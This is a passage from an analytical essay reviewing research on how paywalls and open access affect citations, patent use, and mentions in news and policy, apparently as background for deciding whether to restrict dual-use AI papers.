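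Kurtz and colleagues had given the same reason for their own result in 2005. In an earlier exchange, which Harnad (2004) quoted on the same forum, Kurtz wrote that although the *Astrophysical Journal* charged for subscriptions, "for practical purposes it can represent an open access journal". A January 2007 post on Harnad's blog, Open Access Archivangelism, also described published astronomy papers as effectively 100% open access.

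So the two sides agreed about astronomy before Kurtz and Henneken published their experiment, which limits what the result can settle. Someone who thinks price never affects citations would expect the curves to match. So would someone who thinks price affects only people who cannot pay, since so few of the journal's potential citers were in that position.

Kurtz and Henneken suggested that their result "may have implications for other disciplines". They also wrote that there were excellent arguments for open access, but that a citation advantage was not one of them. Harnad replied that the implications depended on how many researchers in other fields had full access. A longer version of his reply, *Where There's No Access Problem There's No Open Access Advantage*, cites a survey by JISC, a British body that supports digital services in universities. In that survey, 48% of researchers said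 they had difficulty getting the resources they needed for their work. The figure was 53% in the biomedical sciences and 42% in the physical sciences and engineering.

The survey supports Harnad's claim that access problems were common, but it does not show how much they reduced citations. Researchers who have trouble getting some resources may still have access to most of the important journals, and may get the rest from colleagues. Harnad also said that the share of researchers with difficulties roughly matched the reported citation advantage. That is a weak argument, because one figure is a share of researchers and the other is a difference in citations, and the two need not match.

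### How many citations could a barrier cost?

Harnad's argument is easiest to apply to other cases as a formula:

fall in citations = share of would-be citers who lose access × fraction of them who neither find another copy nor cite the paper unread

A would-be citer is someone who would have cited the paper if it had been free. The formula assumes that all would-be citers would have contributed the same number of citations. If the people who lose access publish less than their colleagues, as seems likely at poorer institutions, citations will fall by less than the formula predicts.

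If the barrier had shut out 2% of the astronomers who would otherwise have cited a paper, and half of them had given up on it, citations would have fallen by 1%. Kurtz and Henneken could not have detected a fall that small, because their margin of error was about 10%. To narrow it to 1%, they would have needed roughly 130,000 papers in each group, or about 55 years of the journal's entire output.

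Below are the chances that the comparison would have revealed a loss of access, depending on how many people lost it. These chances assume a standard deviation of 1.3 times the mean and no other difference between the two years.

| Would-be citers who lose access | Fraction of them who do not cite | Fall in citations | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One half | 1% | About 1 in 20, the same as for no effect |
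| 10% | One half | 5% | About 1 in 6 |
| 20% | One half | 10% | About 1 in 2 |
| 48% | One half | 24% | Almost certain |

The last row counts every researcher who reported difficulty in the JISC survey as losing access, which is surely too many. But if that many astronomers had been unable to read the papers, the two curves would have separated visibly. Matching curves therefore suggest either that few potential citers lost access or that those who did usually found a way round the barrier, but they don't show which.

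The value of one half is a guess, and a survey from the same year suggests it is probably too high for astronomers in 1998. In *If it's not on the Web, it doesn't exist at all*, Stevens-Rayburn and Bouton (1998) asked staff at their own institutions, the Space Telescope Science Institute and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, and astronomers in South Africa and India, whether the availability of online resources influenced which papers they cited. Of those who answered, 55 said yes and 64 said no. Some of the 55 meant that online searches had led them to more papers, and being influenced by availability doesn't mean always leaving out a paper that is hard to get.

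Astronomers could still read or cite the journal's papers without an online subscription. Libraries kept the printed journal, and some astronomers in the survey said they regularly used paper copies of journals that were not online. The Astrophysics Data System offered the abstracts for free, so an author could also cite a paper without opening it.

The share who lost access was probably small as well, because the subscription was cheap. The society charged authors for each page it published, and in 1998 these charges brought in 59.8% of its journals' revenue, while institutional subscriptions brought in 26.1%. Boyce said the society did this to keep subscription prices low and distribute the journals more widely. Libraries paid about five cents a page, so the 21,300 pages that the *Astrophysical Journal* published in 1998 would have cost a library roughly $1,100. The print subscription included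 online access.

Like the citation curves, the formula leaves out readers who never cite, such as an amateur astronomer whom the barrier shut out.

Boyce (1999), in *"Double" Licenses*, recalled that in the early days of the electronic journals, astronomers at subscribing institutions did not realise that their libraries had to pay for a licence. The society added a five-second screen at the start of each session to tell readers which library had bought their access, and then let them through without a password. If Kurtz and Henneken's dates are right, they measured the effect of a price on people whose institutions had paid it.

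## Do newer and stronger studies also find little effect on citations?

Kurtz and Henneken relied on a change a journal made for its own reasons, and other accounts contradict their dates. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing at random which articles to make free. Philip Davis, a communications researcher at Cornell University, did this twice.

### Opening articles at random

*Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues, 2008) reports the first trial, which took place in 11 journals of the American Physiological Society. Between January and April 2007, the researchers picked 247 new articles at random and made them free from the day they went online. The other 1,372 stayed behind the subscription barrier for a year, as was usual for the society. The journals' editors had no part in the selection. Authors could opt out beforehand,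 but none did. Quality bias could therefore affect the comparison only by chance, and early access could not affect it because free and closed articles came out at the same time.

People read the free articles more. Over the first six months, these had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more visitors than the closed articles, even after Davis and colleagues excluded known search-engine robots. But they had 24% fewer abstract views, probably because some people who would have stopped at the abstract went straight to the article.

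The extra reading did not lead to extra citations. By the start of 2008, 59% of the free articles had at least one citation, compared with 63% of the closed ones. After adjusting for features such as an article's length and type, Davis and colleagues estimated that free access reduced citations by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19% reduction to a 10% increase. Articles collect few citations in their first year, but after three years the free articles still averaged 10.6 citations and the closed ones 10.7 (Davis, 2010, *Open access publishing, article downloads and citations at 3years*).

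The second trial, *Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011), covered a broader range of fields. It compared 712 randomly opened articles with 2,533 closed ones in 36 journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The free articles again had more downloads in their first year, almost twice as many according to EASE's summary for science editors, *A randomized controlled trial of scientific journal publishing* (2011), and more than twice as many according to Physics Today's *Open access boosts downloads but not citations* (2011). Over three years, the free articles were cited no more often and no sooner than the closed ones.

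Davis's explanation for this was similar to Kurtz's for the astronomy results, and he suggested that the extra readers were mainly people who use research but rarely publish any. Davis and colleagues added that subscriptions don't fully block access, because colleagues and libraries share copies.

### Were the trials too small?

According to Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits*, Stevan Harnad criticised the 2011 trial, partly for its small sample, and said that studies confirming the citation advantage outnumbered the others by eight to one. Davis replied that the trial's strength was ruling out other influences on whether a paper is free, such as an author's willingness to pay a fee.

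Davis was right that a larger sample does not remove quality bias, and eight studies with the same bias are little better than one. But a randomised trial can still be too small to detect a modest effect. Davis and colleagues' physiology trial had enough articles to detect a difference of about 20%, which seemed ample because earlier studies had routinely reported differences of 200% or more. The three-year results were about as precise, with confidence intervals of 9.2 to 12.0 citations for the free articles and 9.6 to 11.8 for the closed ones. If we treat the two averages as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 citations, or 17%.

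For the larger trial, we can use the same formula as for the *Astrophysical Journal*, again assuming that the standard deviation of citations is 1.3 times the mean:

95% margin = 1.96 × 1.3 × √(1/712 + 1/2,533) ≈ 11%

This is close to the margin for the 1998 subscription barrier. A true effect of 8% would have had only about a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance. The trials therefore rule out anything like a doubling of citations, but they could easily have missed an increase of a few per cent.

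Harnad's main objection, in *Open access, readership, citations* (2011), was that the trial lacked a group of articles that their authors had chosen to post. If those articles had shown the usual citation advantage and the randomly opened ones had not, Davis could have attributed the advantage to authors' choices. Without that group, the trial could not rule out that these journals had no advantage to explain. Davis had already answered this criticism of the first trial in a response reproduced on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, explaining that the publisher did not let authors pay for open access at the time and that he could find only 20 self-archived articles.

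The extra group would have helped explain why other studies found an advantage, but it was not needed to find out whether opening an article raises its citations, the question that matters to someone deciding whether to restrict one.

Harnad also noted that most of the closed articles became free after a year, so the trials mostly tested a one-year delay and could understate the effect of a permanent barrier. However, a delay that kept authors from reading the articles should have reduced citations in the second year, when papers written during the closed period were coming out. In the physiology trial, Davis found no significant difference in citations at 12, 18, 24 or 30 months.

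### What happens when institutions require posting?

Harnad and his collaborators reached the opposite conclusion by studying authors who had to post their work. In *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*, Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues (2010) compared voluntary with mandatory self-archiving in a sample of 27,197 articles, a comparison Harnad and Hajjem had also made in 2007. Open access was associated with more citations in both cases, especially for better research, and they concluded that access was the cause.

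Authors who follow a mandate can't hold back their weaker papers, but they still have some choice about whether to comply. The institutions that adopt mandates may also be unusual. And a mandate does not remove the early-access effect if authors post their manuscripts before the journal publishes them.

Partial compliance alone can create an apparent citation advantage. Suppose an institution requires authors to post their papers online, but they post only half. The posted papers average 12 citations and the others average 8, for reasons unrelated to access. The posted papers then have 50% more citations, even though the mandate added none. It would be safer to compare all the institution's papers before and after the mandate, whether or not authors posted them. In this example, the average would be 10 in both periods, correctly showing no effect.

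### Following the same journals over time

Another way to deal with quality bias is to compare a journal with itself before and after it becomes free. McCabe and Snyder (2014), in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations Using a Panel of Science Journals*, did this for 100 journals in ecology, botany, biology and general science. They found out when each annual volume went online and when, if ever, it became free, then tracked citations to it from 1996 to 2005.

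Their estimate of the effect depended heavily on what they held fixed.

| What the calculation allows for | Estimated effect of free access on citations |
|---|---|
| General trends over time | +662% |
| General trends, and differences between journals | +3.8% (not significant) |
| General trends, and differences between annual volumes | −8.7% (not significant) |
| All of the above, and how each journal's citations change with age | +8.1% |

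The 662% comes from comparing free volumes of some journals with closed volumes of others. Because McCabe and Snyder counted citations per volume, this figure reflects a journal's size as well as its quality. The average volume received 894 citations a year, but the 2002 volume of *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which made its back volumes free, received 32,589 in 2004. When they controlled for differences between journals, almost the whole effect disappeared.

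Citations to a volume of these journals also depended on its age, peaking in the second year after publication and then declining. Volumes usually became free during the decline, so a simple before-and-after comparison made free access appear to reduce citations. McCabe and Snyder needed to know how far citations would have fallen without free access.

The journal *Plant Physiology* shows how they could estimate this. In 2001 it made all its volumes from 1996 to 1999 free at once. The 1996 volume had been closed for several years by then, so its citations over those years show how citations to the journal normally change as a volume ages. The 1998 volume became free at a younger age. If its citations then rose above the normal pattern, after allowing for trends in other journals, free access was the likely reason.

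With this correction, McCabe and Snyder estimated that free access raised citations by 8.1%. The standard error was 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13%. This interval is narrower than that of either of Davis's trials, but it depends on a stronger assumption, that publishers did not open volumes in response to unexpected changes in their citations. McCabe and Snyder thought this reasonable because publishers often opened several years of back issues together, apparently for technical convenience.

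The average also combined opposite effects, as free access raised citations to the 50 higher-ranked journals by 8.5% but reduced citations to the 50 lower-ranked ones by 18.5%.

### Citing articles without reading them

McCabe and Snyder (2020) proposed in *Cite Unseen* that free access can reduce an article's citations because some authors who would have cited it without reading it instead read it and decide not to cite it.

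In their model, a reader who comes across an article has three options: ignore it, cite it on the strength of its title or abstract, or get the full text and cite it only if it turns out to be relevant. The expected payoffs are:

- Ignoring it: 0
- Citing it unread: q̄b − (1 − q̄)s
- Reading it: q̄(1 + θ)b − a

Here q̄ is the chance that an average article is relevant to the reader's work, b is what the reader gains from citing a relevant article, and s is the harm to the reader's reputation from citing an irrelevant one. The cost of getting and reading the full text is a, and θ is the extra value of a citation based on reading the article. Free access lowers a and leaves the rest unchanged.

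McCabe and Snyder set q̄ = 0.5, s = 0.25 and θ = 2.5 in one of their simulations. With these values, citing the article unread is worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to a reader for whom b is 0.5. If a is 1 because the article is closed, reading it is worth 0.5 × 3.5 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.125, so the reader cites it unread. If free access lowers a to 0.1, reading it is worth 0.775, so the reader gets the full text. If the article turns out to be irrelevant, it loses a citation it would have had if it were closed.

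Other readers gain more or less from citing. With the simulation's spread of values for b, 1,000 potential readers would behave as follows.

| What readers do | Closed article | Free article |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 197 | 46 |
| Cite it unread | 319 | 0 |
| Read it, then decide | 484 | 954 |

Suppose the article is relevant to nine readers in ten. When it is closed, it gets 755 citations, 319 from people who have not read it and 436 from people who have. When it is free, it gets 859, an increase of 14%. An article relevant to only three readers in ten falls from 464 citations to 286 when it becomes free, a drop of 38%, even though almost twice as many people read it. The percentages depend on the values chosen, but the example shows that citations can fall as readership rises.

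To test the model, McCabe and Snyder sorted articles by the number of citations they received in their first two years, then estimated how free access affected citations in later years. They also counted citations from the article's own field separately from those from other fields.

| Citations in the first two years | Effect on all citations | Effect on citations from the same field | Effect on citations from other fields |
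|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6% (ns) | −15.8% | −16.3% |
| 1 | −12.3% | −11.2% | −19.8% |
| 2–5 | −4.5% (ns) | +1.8% (ns) | −11.8% |
| 6–10 | +1.0% (ns) | +8.4% | −8.7% (ns) |
| 11 or more | +7.7% | +20.5% | +6.5% (ns) |

Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The two right-hand columns cover only botany and ecology journals and group articles by their early citations from the same source, so they do not average to the figures for all citations.

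McCabe and Snyder use "insiders" for people in an article's field and "outsiders" for everyone else. The terms describe a reader's subject, not their access to journals. A chemist at a wealthy university is an outsider to ecology but can probably read every major ecology journal. The losses in the last column therefore do not mean that free access fails to help people without subscriptions. In the model, outsiders are more willing to cite articles they haven't read because few of their colleagues would notice an irrelevant citation. When the articles become free, outsiders read more of them and drop some of those citations.

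The pattern broadly fits the model, but McCabe and Snyder had no data on who had read which articles. Davis's first trial partly supports the model, since full-text downloads rose and abstract views fell when articles became free. In 2014, McCabe and Snyder had suggested another possible cause for the losses. A free article may sit on a large website next to many competitors, and readers may choose a better one. Either explanation could account for the results when articles were also free on PubMed Central, a large medical archive. The most-cited group gained 11.4% and the group with no early citations lost 13.5%, although the loss was only marginally significant.

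These results support Harnad and Hajjem's argument that better papers gain more from free access, but the gains are far smaller than Harnad expected. A dual-use paper alarming enough to restrict would probably be well cited, so the most relevant estimate is the 7.7% gain in the top group. Restricting access to such a paper would reduce its citations by about 7%.

### Budgets, funders and publishing deals

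Other economists have studied changes in access that were unrelated to an article's quality. PNAS let authors pay $1,000 to make their articles free immediately instead of after six months. Authors who pay may differ from those who do not, so Gaulé and Maystre (2011) used the timing of budget cycles, which affects whether authors have money to spend but should not affect the quality of their articles. McCabe and Snyder report that Gaulé and Maystre found little effect on citations. But most researchers who might cite PNAS had access anyway, and the fee removed only a six-month delay.

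In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, made a larger change by requiring authors to put the articles it funded on PubMed Central within 12 months of publication. In *Mandating Access*, Staudt (2019) compared the change in citations to about a million NIH-funded articles with the change for matched articles. He included funded articles whether or not their authors had posted them, so partial compliance could not create a false citation advantage as it could in the study by Gargouri and colleagues.

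Staudt's estimates varied widely with the comparison group and statistical model. In his more credible estimates, the increase in citations was no more than 3.7%, with an upper confidence limit of just under 8%, although the least precise estimate was compatible with an increase of 46.8%. McCabe and Snyder summarise his result as an effect of about 4%. Staudt's main measure could understate the benefit, because he counted citations over two years and an article could still be closed for the first year.

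When an article has a free preprint, the journal's paywall seems to have little effect on its citations. Mueller-Langer and Watt (2018) studied a policy that let authors at certain institutions make their articles in Springer journals free without paying a fee. McCabe and Snyder report that this raised citations by 6–8% for articles without a free preprint, but not for articles with one. Most AI papers have a preprint, so closing only the journal version would probably not change their citations.

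The highest of these estimates, an average increase in citations of 14% from free access, comes from *The Open Access Paradox*, a recent working paper by Wu, Ning and Wang. It studies agreements with publishers under which American universities help pay to make their researchers' articles free to read in subscription journals. Because universities signed these agreements at different times, Wu and colleagues could separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of an author's own choice to make an article free. The agreements raised the share of articles that were free in this way by about 26 percentage points.

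Wu and colleagues found a much smaller effect after adjusting for copies on PubMed Central and in self-archiving repositories. Paying for open access can put an article on PubMed Central, so the adjustment removes some of the real benefit of being free. But for an article that is already free elsewhere, the adjusted figure is the better guide to what paying would add.

### What the 26% in astrophysics compares

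Joshi and Croft estimate that open-access papers in astrophysics get 26% more citations, which is a larger effect than any of these. However, their estimate is misleading because of how they handled paper length.

Joshi and Croft wanted to adjust for length because longer papers tend to get more citations. They could count the characters only in papers whose text was free, so they gave every closed paper a length of zero. Their regression predicts the natural logarithm of citations plus one, and two of its terms differ between open and closed papers:

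0.231 × (1 if open, 0 if closed) + 0.068 × ln(1 + length in characters)

The 26% comes from the first term alone, since e^0.231 is 1.26. It would be correct for an open and a closed paper of the same length. But the calculation gives every closed paper a length of zero, so the 26% compares a closed paper with an open paper that contains no text.

A more realistic comparison uses an open paper of median length, which is 57,840 characters. Both terms then count:

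0.231 + 0.068 × ln(57,841) = 0.231 + 0.068 × 10.97 = 0.977

e^0.977 ≈ 2.7

Joshi and Croft's coefficients therefore imply that citations plus one are about 2.7 times as high for a typical open paper as for an otherwise similar closed paper. If the closed paper had one citation, the open one would have about 4.3. Joshi and Croft knew that their treatment of length was a problem, but they thought the true advantage was probably a few percentage points below 26%, when the gap between typical papers is much larger.

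A 2.7-fold increase in citations is too large to be a plausible effect of free access. If the effect were anything near that size, closing a paper would lose it more than half its citations. Davis could not have missed an effect that large in either trial, and it would also have been obvious when the *Astrophysical Journal* began restricting access.

Selection is a much better explanation. Joshi and Croft suggest that closed papers in the field tend to appear in less prestigious journals, and they name prestige as the most likely source of remaining bias. They did not adjust for the journal. When McCabe and Snyder did not adjust for differences between journals, they got an effect of 662%.

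Joshi and Croft also found that papers with open data had 32% more citations and papers with open code had 16% more. These figures concern the materials AI researchers are more willing to withhold, and the missing lengths do not distort the figures in the same way. But only 337 papers in the sample linked to code and 1,101 to data. Researchers who prepare their code and data for others may also do more careful or useful work, so these figures do not show how many citations a paper would lose if its code or data were withheld.

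### How large is the effect?

Most of the better-designed studies find that free access increases citations by an average of zero to about 8%, and the highest estimate is 14%, from Wu and colleagues. If opening a paper increases its citations by 8%, closing it would reduce them by about 7% (1 − 1/1.08), and a 14% gain corresponds to a loss of about 12%. Several of these studies measured only a delay of six months to a year, so a permanent barrier could reduce citations somewhat more.

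A 7% loss is compatible with the matching citation curves at the *Astrophysical Journal*, because their margin of error was about 10%. We might also expect a smaller loss in astronomy than in other fields. If half of the people who lose access to a paper still cite it, about 14% of would-be citers must lose access for citations to fall by 7%. Losing that many is plausible for an expensive biology journal, but less likely for astronomers in 1998, whose journal was cheap and also available in print at their libraries.

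## Does restriction matter more for readers who lack access or never cite?

Michael Kurtz looked for blocked readers more directly in *How to compare research impact of toll- vs. open-access research* (Kurtz 2004), three years before he compared citations to the *Astrophysical Journal*. He used the logs of the Astrophysics Data System to measure what share of people who looked up an article then opened the full text. For the *Astrophysical Journal*, which nearly every astronomer could read, 87% did. For two journals with tighter restrictions, the figures were 39% and 40%. A commercial publisher sold one of these as part of a large, expensive package. A learned society published the other and limited which computers could open it, so Kurtz had to use a terminal several floors from his office.

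Kurtz assumed that readers of all three journals were equally likely to want the full text. On that assumption, 87% of the people who looked up an article in the restricted journals wanted to read it, but only about 45% of those (39 ÷ 87) succeeded, so the barriers blocked more than half of the potential reads. The assumption may be wrong, because the two restricted journals served one subfield, and astronomers from other subfields may have needed only the abstract.

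In a second message that April, Kurtz estimated that access controls and missing electronic versions blocked 20% of all potential reads in astronomy. Papers in the database had about one citation for every 17 reads, and he wrote that "missing reads translate directly into missing cites". If so, unblocking every read would have raised both reads and citations by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

His later studies do not fit that prediction. They found no change in citations when back issues became free or when the *Astrophysical Journal* began charging. Neither study covers the two restricted journals, but Davis's randomised trials tested the same link in other fields and found that downloads rose but citations did not.

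The ratio of 17 to 1 is an average over all readers, and the readers a barrier stops may not be typical. Even without a barrier, some reading never leads to citation. *Bibliometric properties of article readership information* (2005) divided astronomers' use of papers into four components that decline at different rates as a paper ages, and found that citations followed only two of them.

Some of the blocked readers were probably students, teachers, amateurs and others who would not have written papers. Others may have been astronomers who gave up on online access and read the printed copy instead, which the logs would not record. The barrier kept the paper from only the first group, and citation counts cannot show how those readers would have used it. Patents can provide evidence of use by inventors, who may use research without publishing any.

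### Inventors and the 2008 rule

A patent can cite scientific papers on its front page or in the body of its text. Lawyers and patent examiners add many of the front-page citations, often for legal reasons. Inventors are more likely to have written the citations in the body, so these are better evidence that someone used the paper.

*The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) studied the 2008 open-access rule of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by counting citations in the text of patents. The rule raised the share of NIH-funded articles that were free to read by 50 percentage points. Afterwards, patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often.

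A rise after 2008 could have had other causes, so Bryan and Ozcan checked three comparisons.

| Comparison | What a rise here would have suggested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research without NIH funding | Patents were citing more medical research in general | No change |
| NIH-funded research in journals that the rule did not affect | NIH-funded research had become more useful to industry | No change |
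| Academic citations | The articles had become better or better known | No change |

Patent citations rose only where access had changed. The last comparison also rules out the explanation that the articles became more popular with everyone.

The 12% to 27% increase in patent citations came from opening about half of the articles. If the effect grows in proportion to the share opened, moving all of them from closed to free would raise patent citations by 24% to 54%. This assumes that the articles the rule opened were typical of the rest. On the same assumption, closing a free article would reduce its patent citations by 19% to 35% (1 − 1/1.24 and 1 − 1/1.54), compared with a reduction of about 7% in academic citations in the better studies.

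*The Impacts of Open Access on Scientists, Inventors, and the Public* (Staudt, 2020) makes the contrast less certain. Staudt followed biomedical articles before and after they appeared on PubMed Central. For the typical article, patent citations rose by 2% to 10% and academic citations by 5% to 7%, so inventors did not clearly gain more than scientists. For articles that were free only because of the NIH rule, he estimated that patent citations rose by 37% to 188% and academic citations by 16% to 50%.

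The increase in academic citations conflicts with what Bryan and Ozcan found. But Staudt's higher estimates are unstable. They more than doubled when he left out articles published within six months of the rule, so they are better evidence that inventors responded than of how large the response was.

### Small firms and energy research

A second rule had similar results in a different field. From October 2014, the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to make their new peer-reviewed articles free within a year of publication. *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the laboratories' articles with others in the same 20 journals, before and after the rule. Citations to the laboratories' articles in the body of patents rose by 42% relative to the other articles. Academic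 citations did not change, and any change in front-page patent citations was not statistically significant.

That difference within patents supports the access explanation. Patent examiners and lawyers search the literature as part of their job and usually have access to the databases they need, so a free copy should matter less to them than to an inventor at a small company.

Probst and colleagues also divided patent holders by the number of patents they owned. Those below the median cited the laboratories' research 49% more after the rule, while those above it showed no detectable change. Patent counts are only a rough guide to firm size, but surveys that Probst and colleagues cite also suggest that firms have trouble with access. In one, half of small businesses had difficulty getting useful academic research, and in another, 68% of Danish firms did. These figures are not much higher than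 the 48% of researchers who reported difficulties to JISC. Researchers may have had more ways around a barrier, such as a colleague at another university.

The 42% rise probably overstates the effect of access alone. According to Probst and colleagues, the rule raised the share of the laboratories' articles that were free from about 60% to 90%. If free and closed articles were equally useful to inventors, citations would have risen by at most 50% (90 ÷ 60 = 1.5), and only if inventors never cited closed articles. A 42% rise would mean that they cited free articles nearly ten times as often as closed ones, which is hard to believe.

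The newly opened articles may have been unusually useful, or something else may have changed at the laboratories. Probst and colleagues checked for other changes in journals that made all their articles free anyway, where the rule should have had no effect. Patent citations to the laboratories' articles rose there too, though not significantly. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. It was significant at the 1% level, but if it only just met that threshold, the 95% confidence interval would start at about 9%.

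Probst and colleagues suggest that the effect of full openness could be up to three times their estimate, or 126%, if effects scale proportionally. This scaling is less reliable than the one for the NIH rule because so many of the articles were already free.

Inventors also have to find a paper before its price can deter them. Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, found that patents disproportionately cite free articles in established subscription journals. Articles in fully open journals were at least as close in content to the patents that cited them, but they were less prominent in patent citations. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) likewise found that patents cite closed articles in well-known journals more than articles in fully open ones. But patents cite those closed articles less than articles that authors self-archived or paid to open in subscription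 journals. A free article in an obscure journal may therefore reach fewer inventors than a closed article in a well-known one.

### Researchers in poorer countries

Researchers at poorly funded universities publish, so the papers they cite can show whether access affects them. In *Open access and global participation in science*, Evans and Reimer (2009) found that citations to a journal rose modestly when it became free online, and rose more when it first came online through commercial sources. In poor countries, free access had the larger effect.

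One study used 26 million articles from more than 8,000 journals. The news report *Open access papers used more in developing world* (2009) and Dolgin's *Online access = more citations* put the average gain from free access at about 8%, with wide variation by country.

| Where the citing authors worked | Increase in citations when articles became free |
|---|---|
| England and Germany | About 5% |
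| Bulgaria and Chile | Nearly 20% |
| India | Almost 25% |
| Turkey | More than 25% |
| Brazil | Close to 30% |
| Very poor countries, such as Afghanistan, Uganda and Nepal | 12–16% |

Philip Davis told Dolgin that differences between articles might explain the results. Evans replied that he and Reimer had followed the same articles over time. For example, they took articles that *Science* had published in 2003 and compared their citations in 2004, when they were still closed, with their citations in 2006, when they were free. This deals with differences in quality, but McCabe and Snyder later showed that citations also rise and fall as an article ages.

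Ageing is less of a problem for the comparison between countries, because it would affect English and Brazilian citations in much the same way unless authors in one country tended to cite older work. The gap between 5% and 30% is therefore more trustworthy than the 8% average.

Evans suggested that limited internet access might help explain the smaller gain in the poorest countries, since making an article free online does not help people who cannot get online. He added that low incomes make it hard to get an education and become a scientist. A shortage of scientists would keep the number of extra citations small, but it would not by itself lower the percentage increase, because each country's increase is measured against its own citations.

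Davis offered another explanation on The Scholarly Kitchen (2009). Programmes such as HINARI and AGORA already gave researchers in developing countries free access to subscription journals, and Evans and Reimer had not allowed for them. If Davis was right, many researchers in the poorest countries had nothing to gain when a journal became free to everyone, because it was already free to them. The country figures fit this explanation, but they also fit Evans's, in which something other than price was holding readers back.

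Staudt sorted citing authors by their country's income and found that the increase in citations came mainly from the richest third of countries, where he had expected researchers to have access already. The estimates for the other two thirds were generally smaller and not statistically significant. He suggested that PubMed Central might have made articles easier to find, or that the increase came from less wealthy universities within rich countries.

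Harnad had made a related criticism of Evans and Reimer, telling Dolgin that they should have compared "the Harvards and the have nots" within the developed world. That comparison would separate the effect of library budgets from other differences between England and Brazil, such as the number of laboratories.

A newer and larger study, *Open access research outputs receive more diverse citations* (Huang, Neylon and colleagues, 2024), examined 19 million publications and 420 million citations, according to The Publication Plan's *Open access publishing* (2024). It found that free publications received citations from a broader range of institutions, regions and fields than closed ones.

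Quality bias could produce this association, since a paper of wide interest may be more likely both to become free and to attract citations from many places. According to PsyPost, Huang and colleagues thought that the consistency of the pattern across their analyses addressed such concerns, but the same bias could affect every analysis. It is doubtful that access caused the broader range of fields, because McCabe and Snyder found that free access mostly reduced citations from other fields. An effect on the range of regions has better support, since it agrees with Evans and Reimer's findings.

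### News, policy documents and Wikipedia

Journalists, officials and Wikipedia editors often have no university library account, and they leave a public record when they mention a paper. *Evaluating open access advantages for citations and altmetrics (2011–2021)* (Taylor, 2026) compared free and closed articles among 33 million published in that period. For each source of mentions, it divided the share of free articles mentioned at least once by the same share for closed articles. A ratio of 2 means that free articles were twice as likely to be mentioned.

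| Where the article was mentioned | Ratio of free to closed articles, lowest and highest year |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.99–1.09 |
| Patents | 1.41–1.87 |
| Wikipedia | 1.80–2.08 |
| News | 1.93–2.47 |
| Blogs | 2.22–2.77 |
| Policy documents | 1.63–3.42 |

The ratio for academic papers is low partly because an article can easily get one citation. Among articles published in 2011, free ones had 62% more citations on average than those that were not free. Among articles from 2021, they had 8% more. Even so, the ratios are larger for most of the people we would expect to lack access.

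These ratios do not show how much of the difference access caused. A university that promotes a paper to journalists may also be more willing to pay to make it free. Some mentions have little to do with human readers. The ratio for blogs in the physical sciences roughly doubled in 2016, largely because a semi-automated site began posting about astronomy preprints. The highest ratios for policy documents come from 2020 and 2021, when publishers made much COVID-19 research free and governments urgently needed it.

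Results for policy documents also differ by field. *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024) describes a study by Zong and colleagues in which free papers on library and information science had more policy citations. Taylor cites a study by Hadad and Aharony that found no such advantage in medicine.

Taylor's result for news is harder to attribute to authors' choices about which articles to open. The share of free articles grew from 32% to 55% over the period. If authors had first opened only their best work, the advantage should have shrunk as they opened more ordinary papers. The advantage in academic citations did shrink, but the ratio for news stayed above 2 in every year except 2021.

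Staudt has better evidence on Wikipedia because he could see when each article became free. After articles went onto PubMed Central, they had 16% to 46% more Wikipedia citations than similar articles that stayed off it, but only 5% to 7% more academic citations. He adjusted for the citations each article already had, which removes some of the quality bias. But Wikipedia citations are rare, at little more than one per thousand articles in the first six months. His estimate of the NIH rule's effect was also too imprecise to be useful.

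### Free and pirated copies

Restricting access to a paper has less effect if a free copy exists elsewhere, unless that copy is inconvenient to reach. Kurtz noted in 2004 that many of the astronomy papers his users could not open were on arXiv, but he thought the arXiv copies made little difference because leaving the database for another website put people off.

Pirate libraries give away papers that publishers charge for. Maddi, Abdin and De Pretis (2026), in *Open science, open innovation?*, looked up nearly a million papers that inventors had cited in the text of US patents. Only 29% were legally free, but 85% were free either legally or through Sci-Hub, the best-known pirate library.

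The 85% measures availability on Sci-Hub, not use by inventors. Maddi and colleagues matched the papers against a list of Sci-Hub's holdings from February 2022, whatever the date of the patent. Sci-Hub opened in September 2011, so an inventor who filed a patent in 2005 could not have used it. Later inventors may have read the same papers through an employer's subscription. To measure how much piracy weakens a barrier, researchers would need to know which copy each inventor read, or compare inventors who could reach Sci-Hub with those who could not.

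The Department of Energy's rule offers some indirect evidence. It took effect three years after Sci-Hub opened, yet small patent holders cited the laboratories' research more once it was legally free. If they had already been getting everything they wanted from Sci-Hub, the rule should have made little difference. Some may not have known about the site, and others may have avoided it because a company that uses pirated papers risks legal trouble. The same barrier would be less likely to stop people who don't mind breaking the law.

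### Lacking access but able to use the paper

These results suggest that a barrier has more effect on people with less access to a well-stocked library, provided they have the means to use what they read. The small patent holders in Probst and colleagues' study may have lacked journal subscriptions, but they had technical staff and enough money to apply for patents.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of three groups want to use a paper. The numbers below are invented to show how the two conditions combine.

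| Group | Lack access | Share of those who could use the paper | People the barrier stops from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at wealthy universities | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Engineers at small firms | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Members of the public | 900 | 2% | 18 |

The barrier keeps 45 times as many members of the public as university researchers from reading the paper, but it keeps the same number in each group from using it. It has by far the largest effect on the engineers, who often lack access and often have the skills and equipment to act on what they read. Kurtz and colleagues attribute the flat citation rates in astronomy to the opposite situation, in which almost anyone who could afford to do the research could also afford the journals.

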